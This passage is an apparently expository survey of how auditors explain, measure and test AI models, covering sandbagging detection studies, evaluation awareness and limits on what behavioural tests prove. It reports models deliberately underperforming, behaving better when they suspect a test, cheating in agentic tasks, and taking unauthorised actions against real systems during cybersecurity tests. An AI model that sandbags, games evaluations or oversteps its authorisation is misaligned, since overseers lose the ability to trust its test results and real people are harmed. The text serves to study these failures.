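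With unrestricted maps, passing the test is not evidence that a network uses a given algorithm. The identified set contains every algorithm that solves the task, and even an untrained network can pass.

### What linear maps add

A rotation can mix $D$ and $E$, but it cannot compute whether they are equal, so no rotation would let our algorithm pass every swap in the second coin network. Limiting the maps to rotations makes it possible for an explanation to fail.

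It also adds an assumption about how networks store information. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model got better at the task during training, while a flexible non-linear map was almost perfect throughout. This suggests that linear maps reveal more about what the model has learned, although they sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot give a formal reason for preferring linear maps.

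Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. A linear search may miss a variable stored this way. On the coin-like task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear maps did well in every layer. The scores alone cannot show whether the third layer no longer kept $P$ and $Q$ separate or stored them non-linearly.

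Linear maps can also favour explanations that reveal very little. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) studies a GPT-2 model trained to add three numbers. One hypothesis, that a layer contains everything needed for the total, was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it doesn't specify the order of the additions. Another, that the model adds the first two numbers before the third, was only partly accurate in the middle layers. The paper suggests explaining different inputs with different algorithms, and leaving some inputs without a detailed explanation. Explaining more inputs in detail made the explanation less accurate.

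### New inputs and other networks

Testing maps on new kinds of input can also rule out contrived ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

Geiger and colleagues think this is the right place to look for a solution. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some map can fit, because we can use the map to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered questions, such as ones that gave a price in Turkish lira. This requirement rules out maps that only fit their training examples, but it would not help us choose between the two methods in the first coin network, since both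 work for every input.

We could instead treat some explanations as equivalent. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), two abstractions differ only in their labels if they group the network's states the same way. For example, one might label a matching pair 1 and the other might label it 0.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) extend this idea to different networks. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence, they make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect how it does the task. They check whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variants than those of the other network. If there is no consistent difference, the equivalence score is close to 1.

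One experiment compared networks using six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different algorithms based on sorting scored 0.43 with each other on average, but only 0.01 with algorithms based on counting. On the "John and Mary" task, average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

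A researcher could use this method to study a small model and apply the conclusions to a larger one, but it doesn't reveal what algorithm the models share. For the language models, it also relied on circuits that other researchers had found. If those circuits left out something important, the variants might not share the original model's algorithm.

### Repairing a network and certifying it

Having several valid explanations of a network is harmless if they all lead to the same action. Suppose a bank's network has two circuits that can each use a customer's postcode to lower their credit score, and a researcher has found only one. Deleting that circuit might not help, because the other would still work. Removing the postcode from the inputs would stop both, as long as no other input reveals it. The bank can make this repair without knowing which circuit matters more, and can test it by checking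 that changing a customer's postcode affected the score before the repair but doesn't afterward.

Certifying that a network lacks a goal, such as avoiding being switched off, is much harder. A researcher may find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour in every test and contains no sign of the goal. But another circuit might contain it, or the goal might affect behaviour only in situations the tests left out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, so the goal could also lie in the unexplained part. A linear search that finds nothing is evidence that the goal is absent only if the network would store the goal linearly. Using unrestricted maps would not solve this, since such maps can make even an untrained network appear to follow an algorithm.

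Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale analysed GPT-2 on the "John and Mary" task using 15,840 combinations of published settings, and turned the resulting circuits into standard statements about how the model works. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common attributed it mainly to late layers.

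Some of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they emphasised, the statements still differed 27% of the time. At a fixed size, the circuits agreed more often than random ones did, so they contained some information about the model. The study covers one small model and one task, but it shows that two auditors could follow published methods and give contradictory accounts of the same system.

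## Measuring what a model can do

An auditor may not need to explain how a model works if they can show that it cannot do serious harm, such as helping someone break into a power company's network. To show this, they need to know the best the model can do, but a test shows only what it did on one occasion.

A model's capability at a task is the best performance anyone can get from it within a stated budget of prompting, tools and training. Suppose a model solves 12 of 100 hacking exercises when an evaluator just pastes them in, 31 when it can also run commands on a computer, and 45 when it gets ten attempts at each. Leaving aside luck and leaked answers, each score is a lower bound but not an upper bound on what the model can do with a larger budget, because someone with more resources could always repeat the same method and might find a better one.

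Bringing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists common techniques, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it internet access, and choosing the best of several answers. It cites research in which such techniques gave the same improvement as 5 to 20 times more training compute. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) notes that people have sometimes discovered a model's abilities long after its release.

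A low score has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may apply.

| Why the score is low | What might raise it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Teaching it |
| Poor elicitation | Better prompts, more tools, more attempts |
| The model refuses to help | Testing a version trained to comply with harmful requests |
| The model underperforms deliberately, known as sandbagging | Training it on correct answers |

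If a capable model gives the same answers a weaker one would, the two are observationally equivalent on that test, and the score alone cannot show which of them produced it.

### Forecasts and upper bounds

The reason for a low score does not matter if we only want to forecast scores on similar questions under the same conditions. A company choosing a chatbot to answer customers' emails can test it on past emails with the prompt it plans to use. If the chatbot handles 60% of them well, the company can expect it to handle about 60% of similar emails well in future, whether the failures come from inability or from a bad prompt.

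A developer deciding whether to publish a hacking model's weights needs an upper bound on what other people could do with it, including by methods the developer has not tried. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as an evaluation that produces such a bound, and distinguishes two kinds.

To bound what people could do by misusing a model, the developer has a red team play the attackers and argues that the team is at least as capable as the real attackers. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model. This argument doesn't bound what the model might do on its own initiative, because the model may behave differently in use than it does for the red team. To bound that, the developer has to argue that elicitation has removed any tendency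 of the model to underperform.

### An auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could recognise deliberate underperformance. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. It also gave some of the models harmless quirks, such as switching languages while reasoning. As in a model recovery test, the researchers knew the right answer, because the red team could switch the underperformance off. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the two models without training any of them, and then another 80 in which it could train them.

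Without training, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and was willing to release only one model, which was a sandbagger. One of the honest models was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The blue team expected better performance from a model of that apparent size, and put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%. The rules of the game rewarded extreme probabilities, so this figure may be exaggerated.

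Prompting was unreliable because many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the honest models' scores at least as much as the sandbaggers'. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the blue team could not use a trusted model as a baseline. Deception probes gave the right signal for one sandbagger, but they also responded to an honest model's habit of using double negatives.

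Training worked much better. For each test, the blue team trained the model repeatedly on one correct demonstration. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the researchers learned this about one of them only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time. The blue team classified two of the five models correctly.

Honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions. At noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves from the demonstration. The size of the gain was also a poor measure of how much ability a model had hidden. One sandbagger gained about 35 points on hacking exercises after training, but only 13 when the red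 team switched off its underperformance.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on a task before measuring how well they can do it. This suits a developer who needs an upper bound on a model's ability and doesn't need to know whether the model had been concealing that ability or had been poorly elicited. It is less useful to someone investigating whether a model is deceptive, since the improvement after training could have either cause.

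The two sandbaggers were variants of the same Llama model, and the red team had trained them directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance might be harder to elicit from a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. Training on one task did not always improve performance on another, and a task such as open-ended research may have no correct demonstration to train on.

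### Scoring worse than chance

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when a patient may be faking memory loss, perhaps to support a compensation claim. They sometimes give the patient a multiple-choice test on which someone who knows nothing would score at chance.

On 100 questions with four options each, a person who guesses gets 25 right on average. They get 20 or fewer about 15% of the time, 15 or fewer about 1% of the time, and 10 or fewer about once in 7,000 tests. A score of 10 is therefore strong evidence that the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. For example, someone who knows 60 answers, deliberately gets those wrong, and guesses the other 40 will score about 10.

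A score near 25 does not show that the person knows nothing. Someone who knows 60 answers could give 15 of them correctly, deliberately get the other 45 wrong and guess the rest, which also gives about 25. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking. Inferring from a below-chance score that someone is faking also requires that wrong answers have no other systematic cause. If the questions are about common misconceptions, an honest person who holds them could score well below 25.

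Cacioli tested whether this method would work on three small language models. The models answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then with an instruction to underperform. Each question had ten options, so chance was 10%. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, so none fell below chance. Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama, scored lower because it chose options E and F much more often, regardless of which option was correct.

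Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers, although the instruction to underperform had not led them to do so. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, their accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and 3.0%.

A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), repeated the questions with the options rotated into new positions. When told to underperform, Llama chose E 51% of the time in the original order and 50% after the rotation. Its accuracy after the rotation was 72% when E was correct and 4% when A was, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly. Llama would therefore have scored below chance on a test whose right answers were all in position A, simply because it chose other letters more often.

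The evidence for a fixed letter preference is weaker on individual questions. Llama kept the same letter after the rotation only 37% of the time, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirming such a preference. Llama also picked E more often when E was correct, so its knowledge still had some influence on its answers.

Other tests look at the pattern of right and wrong answers. Item response theory, which is also used to design exams, gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones does not fit the expected pattern. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a check for such misfits with a 10% false-alarm rate caught at least 90% of the runs in which prompts told models to underperform selectively. It caught only 35% of the runs in which models underperformed across the board. Comparing each model's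 ability with its earlier results raised detection to between 94% and 97%, but a new model has no earlier results.

A sequence of scores can help reveal sandbagging if we know what the sandbagger is trying to achieve. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that wants to do dangerous things and knows that the evaluator will withdraw it if its total danger score reaches a threshold. In one simulation, the agent's preferred action scored 78 points per task on average, and the threshold was 1,000 points over 50 tasks. The optimal strategy was to take this action for roughly the first 5 to 10 tasks and then mix in much safer ones. An incapable agent would have no reason to show this drop in scores. Dyer and colleagues use this model to build a statistical test for sandbagging, but the test relies on the agent planning as they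 assume.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

When training raises a score, the model may already have had the ability or have learned it from the training examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure how much the examples contributed.

Before training on each example, we record how surprising its correct answer is to the model, measured in bits. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 1/4 carries 2 bits of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit. Let $\ell_i$ be the surprise at example $i$, and let $L$ be the average surprise on new examples once training is over. The excess description length is

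$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

Suppose two models train on 1,000 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both finish at 0.2 bits. The first reaches 0.2 bits after one example, so its excess description length is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its excess description length is about 900 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second got about 500 times as much information from the examples.

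One example can be enough if the model only needs to find out what we want. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies to "What is 2 + 2?" If a model can already add, a single example shows it which kind of reply to give, but one example would not teach a model to add.

The best evidence for this measure comes from experiments in which researchers controlled what the model already knew. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* finds the same contrast between revealing and teaching across several families of models, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. However, the measure depends on the training method, has not been extended to reinforcement learning, and can fail to distinguish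 learning a skill from learning the format of the answers.

We can also test whether a model already has a skill by making changes too small or too uninformative to teach it. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 400 bytes, which leaves very little room for a new skill.

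In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted four models to give wrong answers, then switched off some of the models' attention heads, the components that move information between words. They chose heads whose activity had become less coordinated with that of related heads. Switching these off restored more of the lost accuracy than switching off random heads did on average, and lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points. The researchers did not change the weights or use the correct answers to choose heads, so the gain cannot have come from teaching the models. But to find the heads, they first had to run the model under honest instructions, and an evaluator who can do that can measure the ability directly.

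Reinforcement learning is a harder case. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after this kind of training. The original model solved them 23.5% of the time on a single random attempt and solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. For these problems, training made the model more reliable at something it could already do. A user who could not tell which of the 64 answers were right would still benefit greatly from the training.

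*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes greater reliability from a wider "capability boundary", the set of problems a model could solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this boundary includes almost every problem, because a language model normally gives every possible string of text some tiny probability. The stated budget must therefore include the number of attempts.

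Reinforcement learning can also extend what a model does within a fixed number of attempts. If a model fails a problem every time, the training has no success to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave a model guidance from a teacher on a few such problems, so that it sometimes succeeded and training could build on that. This improved its results over 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes similar evidence that training on a stronger model's answers adds new abilities, although researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds by itself.

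Some cases fall in between. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to recall the identifiers of medical terms. The models learned the pairs of terms and identifiers they already partly knew more accurately than the rest. The training seems to have strengthened a weak association for some pairs and created a new one for others.

When we bound misuse, whether training reveals an ability or teaches it matters mainly because it affects how many examples an attacker needs. Far more people can find one example than can assemble thousands. But if an attacker already has 50 examples and training on them makes a model dangerous, it makes no difference whether they revealed the ability or taught it.

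### What evaluators report and what they can conclude

The European Union published a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is meant to help them comply with the AI Act, though following it is voluntary, as explained by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods. These methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model.

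The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, also compared what eight developers had reported about their leading models by November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described giving their models tools and repeated attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI had also tested versions trained to comply with harmful requests, although OpenAI did not specify which tests used them. The Institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. If any of these models scored low, readers could not tell how much effort had gone into eliciting its abilities.

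If a model solves nearly every task in a test, we learn only that its ability exceeds what the test can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that most tasks behind the organisation's original measure of AI capability took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer tasks as models improved.

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, allows ten attempts per task and trains the model on 16 demonstrations, and the best score is 45%. This shows that the model reached 45% with this budget. If the tasks resemble real attacks and the evaluator is at least as skilled as the likely attackers, the evaluator can also reasonably conclude that attackers with a similar budget would probably not do much better. To conclude that the model cannot exceed 45%, the evaluator must also assume that the elicitation brought out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue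 in *Declare and Justify* that developers often cannot justify this assumption yet, and that regulators should require them to state and defend it.

Redwood Research describes several ways even careful training could miss an ability. Human demonstrations may be worse than a strategy that suits the model. In one set of research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. There may also be too few dangerous tasks to train on. If a developer trains on five of ten tasks and tests on the other five, the model could underperform on just one task, which might be among the five used for testing.

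A developer can allow for such gaps with a safety margin. For example, if it expects serious harm to become possible at a score of 70%, it can add safeguards at 45%. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as elicitation techniques improve and restrict access if the score rises. Once the developer has published the weights, the margin has to cover every technique that anyone invents later.

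## What behavioural tests can say about untested situations

A model that could do serious harm may still be safe to use if it reliably avoids causing it. To check this, auditors put the model in situations where it could misbehave, such as coming across a customer's password during a routine task, and record what it does. They want to know how it will behave after release, when it will meet situations no test covered.

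### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each test, and the tests are independent. It passes all 3,000 of them with probability $(1-p)^{3000}$. We can find the failure rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.001.$$

If $n$ tests produce no failures, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly $3/n$. For 3,000 tests, that limit is about 0.1%.

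A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. A model that meets a million such situations a day could fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests. The tests also may not be independent. If an auditor writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, and the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the 3,000 tests count as only 30, and the limit is 9.5%.

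The limit applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. If the tests leave out a kind of situation that makes up 10% of real use, the model might fail every time in that 10%, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 10.1%.

The problem is worse if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, for example by deliberately underperforming on capability tests. If it detects all 3,000 tests, its record provides no evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't detect one. If it detects 96% of them, only the other 120 provide such evidence. A clean record on those 120 puts an upper limit of about 2.5% on the failure rate, and only for real situations that resemble them.

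### The alignment verifiability theorem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, tests cannot verify a system's alignment. The theorem describes a system by its policy $\pi(a \mid h, z)$, the probability that it takes action $a$ given the interaction so far $h$ and a signal $z$. The signal is anything the system can observe that correlates with being tested, such as an implausible company name.

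The first premise is that the auditor sees only a finite set of interactions, which is true of every real audit. The second is that some of the possible policies respond to the signal, which is plausible because a language model can follow an instruction like "refuse if this looks like a test". The third is that two of the possible policies agree in every tested interaction but differ in some others.

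Two policies that agree throughout the tests are observationally equivalent. The probability of any test transcript is the probability of the auditor's messages multiplied by the probability of the system's replies, so both policies give every transcript the same probability.

The third premise assumes most of the conclusion, since an auditor cannot distinguish two policies that agree in every situation the auditor tests. To this extent, the theorem restates the ordinary limits of induction, which also apply to a bridge that has carried 3,000 lorries and might collapse under the next one. The proof doesn't need the second premise, which only makes the third more believable.

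Awareness of testing adds a further problem because it defeats the usual remedy, random sampling. Health inspectors who worry that a restaurant is dirty on some days can visit on random days. But if the staff recognise inspectors and clean the kitchen whenever one arrives, more random visits won't help unless the inspectors look like customers.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let $I$ be the amount of information, in nats, that everything the system sees gives about which setting it is in, if the two are equally likely. The probability of any kind of behaviour can then differ between the settings by at most

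$$\sqrt{2I}.$$

If the evidence never favours one setting by more than 55 to 45, then $I$ is at most 0.005 and behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points. This limit is useful for common behaviours but too loose for rare failures. To keep the difference within 0.1 percentage points, the evidence must never favour one setting by more than 50.05 to 49.95.

A simulation shows how much failure rates in tests and in use can differ when the signal is obvious. Agents had to cross a grid that contained lava and a bridge. Blue guardrails always surrounded the bridge in tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoided the lava, while another took a risky shortcut when the guardrails were missing. Over 100,000 runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the tests and the second failed 0.008%. In use, they failed 0.024% and 48.4% of the time, respectively. Removing the guardrails from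 a few tests would have revealed the problem, but an auditor would first have had to suspect that they mattered.

Santos-Grueiro then trained a small Llama model to output "refuse" when its instructions indicated a test and "comply" when they indicated real use. With the original instructions, it chose the right label for every new prompt. This shows that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one. With reworded instructions, the model gave a valid label in only a third of 2,880 trials, and only one of those labels was "comply". An auditor who varied the wording would have noticed something odd but would almost never have seen the model output "comply".

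### Predicting an agent's choice after a change

The theorem allows a system to do anything outside the tests. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that we can sometimes predict more if we assume the system is a competent agent.

They assume that the agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world, and that it is right about the effects of each action in the environment where we observed it. They call this second condition grounding. They also assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its model, and that we can observe that utility. We then want to predict what the agent will do after something in the environment changes.

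In a variation on their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to help as many patients as possible recover. Among patients with normal blood pressure, 90% recover with A and 30% with B. The hospital now plans to give every patient a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal. The AI knows how patients whose blood pressure was already normal respond to A and B. It has never seen how the other patients respond after taking the second drug, so it could believe anything about them.

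| Patients who already had normal blood pressure | Recovery the AI could expect with A | Recovery the AI could expect with B | What we can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36–96% | 12–72% | Nothing |
| 90% | 81–91% | 27–37% | It will choose A |

In the second row, the lowest figure for A is the 81% of all patients who had normal blood pressure and recovered with it. The highest figure for B adds the 10% of patients about whom the AI has no evidence to the 27% who recovered. Even the AI's most pessimistic view of A is 44 points better than its most optimistic view of B, so we can predict its choice without knowing its model. In general, we can rule out B if

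$$P_A(\text{normal, recovers}) + P_B(\text{normal, does not recover}) > 1.$$

With these recovery rates, this requires more than 62.5% of patients to have already had normal blood pressure. In the paper's example the figure is 40%, so the AI might choose either treatment. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if we and the AI know only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, no data can rule out any choice.

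The assumption that we can observe the agent's utility is a serious limitation for an audit, since the agent's goal is often what the auditor is trying to find out. Suppose we know only that the AI counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes. It might also count every patient who fails to recover with B as a success, so we can no longer rule out B. If we also know that it counts at most 10% of non-recoveries as successes, it must expect a success rate of at least 73% with A and at most 43% with B, so we can again predict that it will choose A.

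We can apply the same method to awareness of testing by treating whether the agent thinks it is in a test as the variable. If the agent recognised every test, we have no data on how it acts when it does not think it is in one. The probability of each action in that case could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

### What models do when they suspect a test

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level in a few months.

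Given the 96% figure, an auditor cannot assume the model believed these tests were real use, but the figure does not measure how the model behaves in real use. The model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and it might have the same suspicion in many real conversations. It might also behave the same way whether or not it is suspicious, and then its awareness would not bias the results.

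cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this consistency "evaluation invariance". The post examines Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with access to the model's internals linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether these choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

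Researchers can measure the effect by changing what a model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task on which models often cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. But researchers who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line included would have greatly underestimated how often it cheats without it.

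An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially if the description was correct, and worsened them substantially if it was wrong. For example, a model that thinks a safety test is measuring persistence might try to get past a restriction it would otherwise respect.

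These results may be compatible, because the line peralice added mentioned behaviour, which hinted at what the test measured. They suggest that auditors should ask models what they think a test is for, as well as whether they think it is a test.

A mistaken belief about being in a test can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test with internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating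 bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses a model that behaves well unless it is sure its actions are real. Such a model could pass a test even if it thought the situation was probably real. To predict its behaviour, an auditor would need to know how often it becomes certain that it is in real use, which the 96% figure does not measure.

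### Making tests harder to recognise

Building tests from real conversations can make them more realistic, because the prompts are as varied and untidy as those in actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes users' conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details, and has an unreleased model continue them. However, people may use a new model in new ways, and replaying old conversations cannot show how the model would behave when they do.

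Outside auditors rarely have such records. They could use public collections of conversations, but OpenAI warns that people now use AI differently, so older ones may not include current failures.

It is also hard to check whether a test is realistic enough. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use requires data from use, which auditors don't have before release. Checking a probe meant to detect whether a model is aware of being tested requires the same data.

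Brazilek and Ornament propose making real use look more like a test. This also reduces the information $I$ that a model has about which setting it is in, and it could restrain a model that misbehaves only when certain it is in real use. But it would not improve the model's goals, and it works only while the model remains unsure.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 interviews with experts, who disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence.

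### Evidence from outside the tests

Records of real use avoid the problem of realism, but reviewers may miss failures. If they catch only half, 3,000 records with no detected failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. A fourth case was in transcripts the search had left out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources, and found no others as serious. Records of use also come too late to prevent a failure that is irreversible the first time it happens.

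Researchers with access to a model's internals can directly reduce its suspicion that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that its suspicion had been improving its behaviour, although steering may have changed other things too. As with circuits, several explanations of the internals may fit the same result.

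Training history can help an auditor distinguish a safe model from one that misbehaves only outside tests, which behavioural tests cannot do. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is safe, a 5% chance that it misbehaves in 1% of situations whether or not it is in a test, and a 5% chance that it misbehaves only outside tests. After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can practically rule out the second possibility. The chance that the model is safe rises to 94.7%, and the chance that it misbehaves only outside tests rises to 5.3%. The ratio between these two is still 18 to 1, and more tests of the same kind will not change it.

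Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this kind of evidence to argue that severe hidden misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely. It draws on experience with earlier models, the training processes and an alignment assessment. It lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than Anthropic believes. Outsiders may find the evidence about training hard to check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

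An auditor could also try to show that every goal the model might plausibly have would lead to acceptable behaviour. In the hospital example, any goal that counts at least 90% of recoveries and at most 10% of non-recoveries as successes leads the AI to choose A. A developer knows what it rewarded during training, which helps narrow the list of plausible goals. But a model rewarded for curing patients in a simulated hospital could have learned to cure patients or to do whatever scores well in simulations, and only the first goal gives it a reason to cure real patients.
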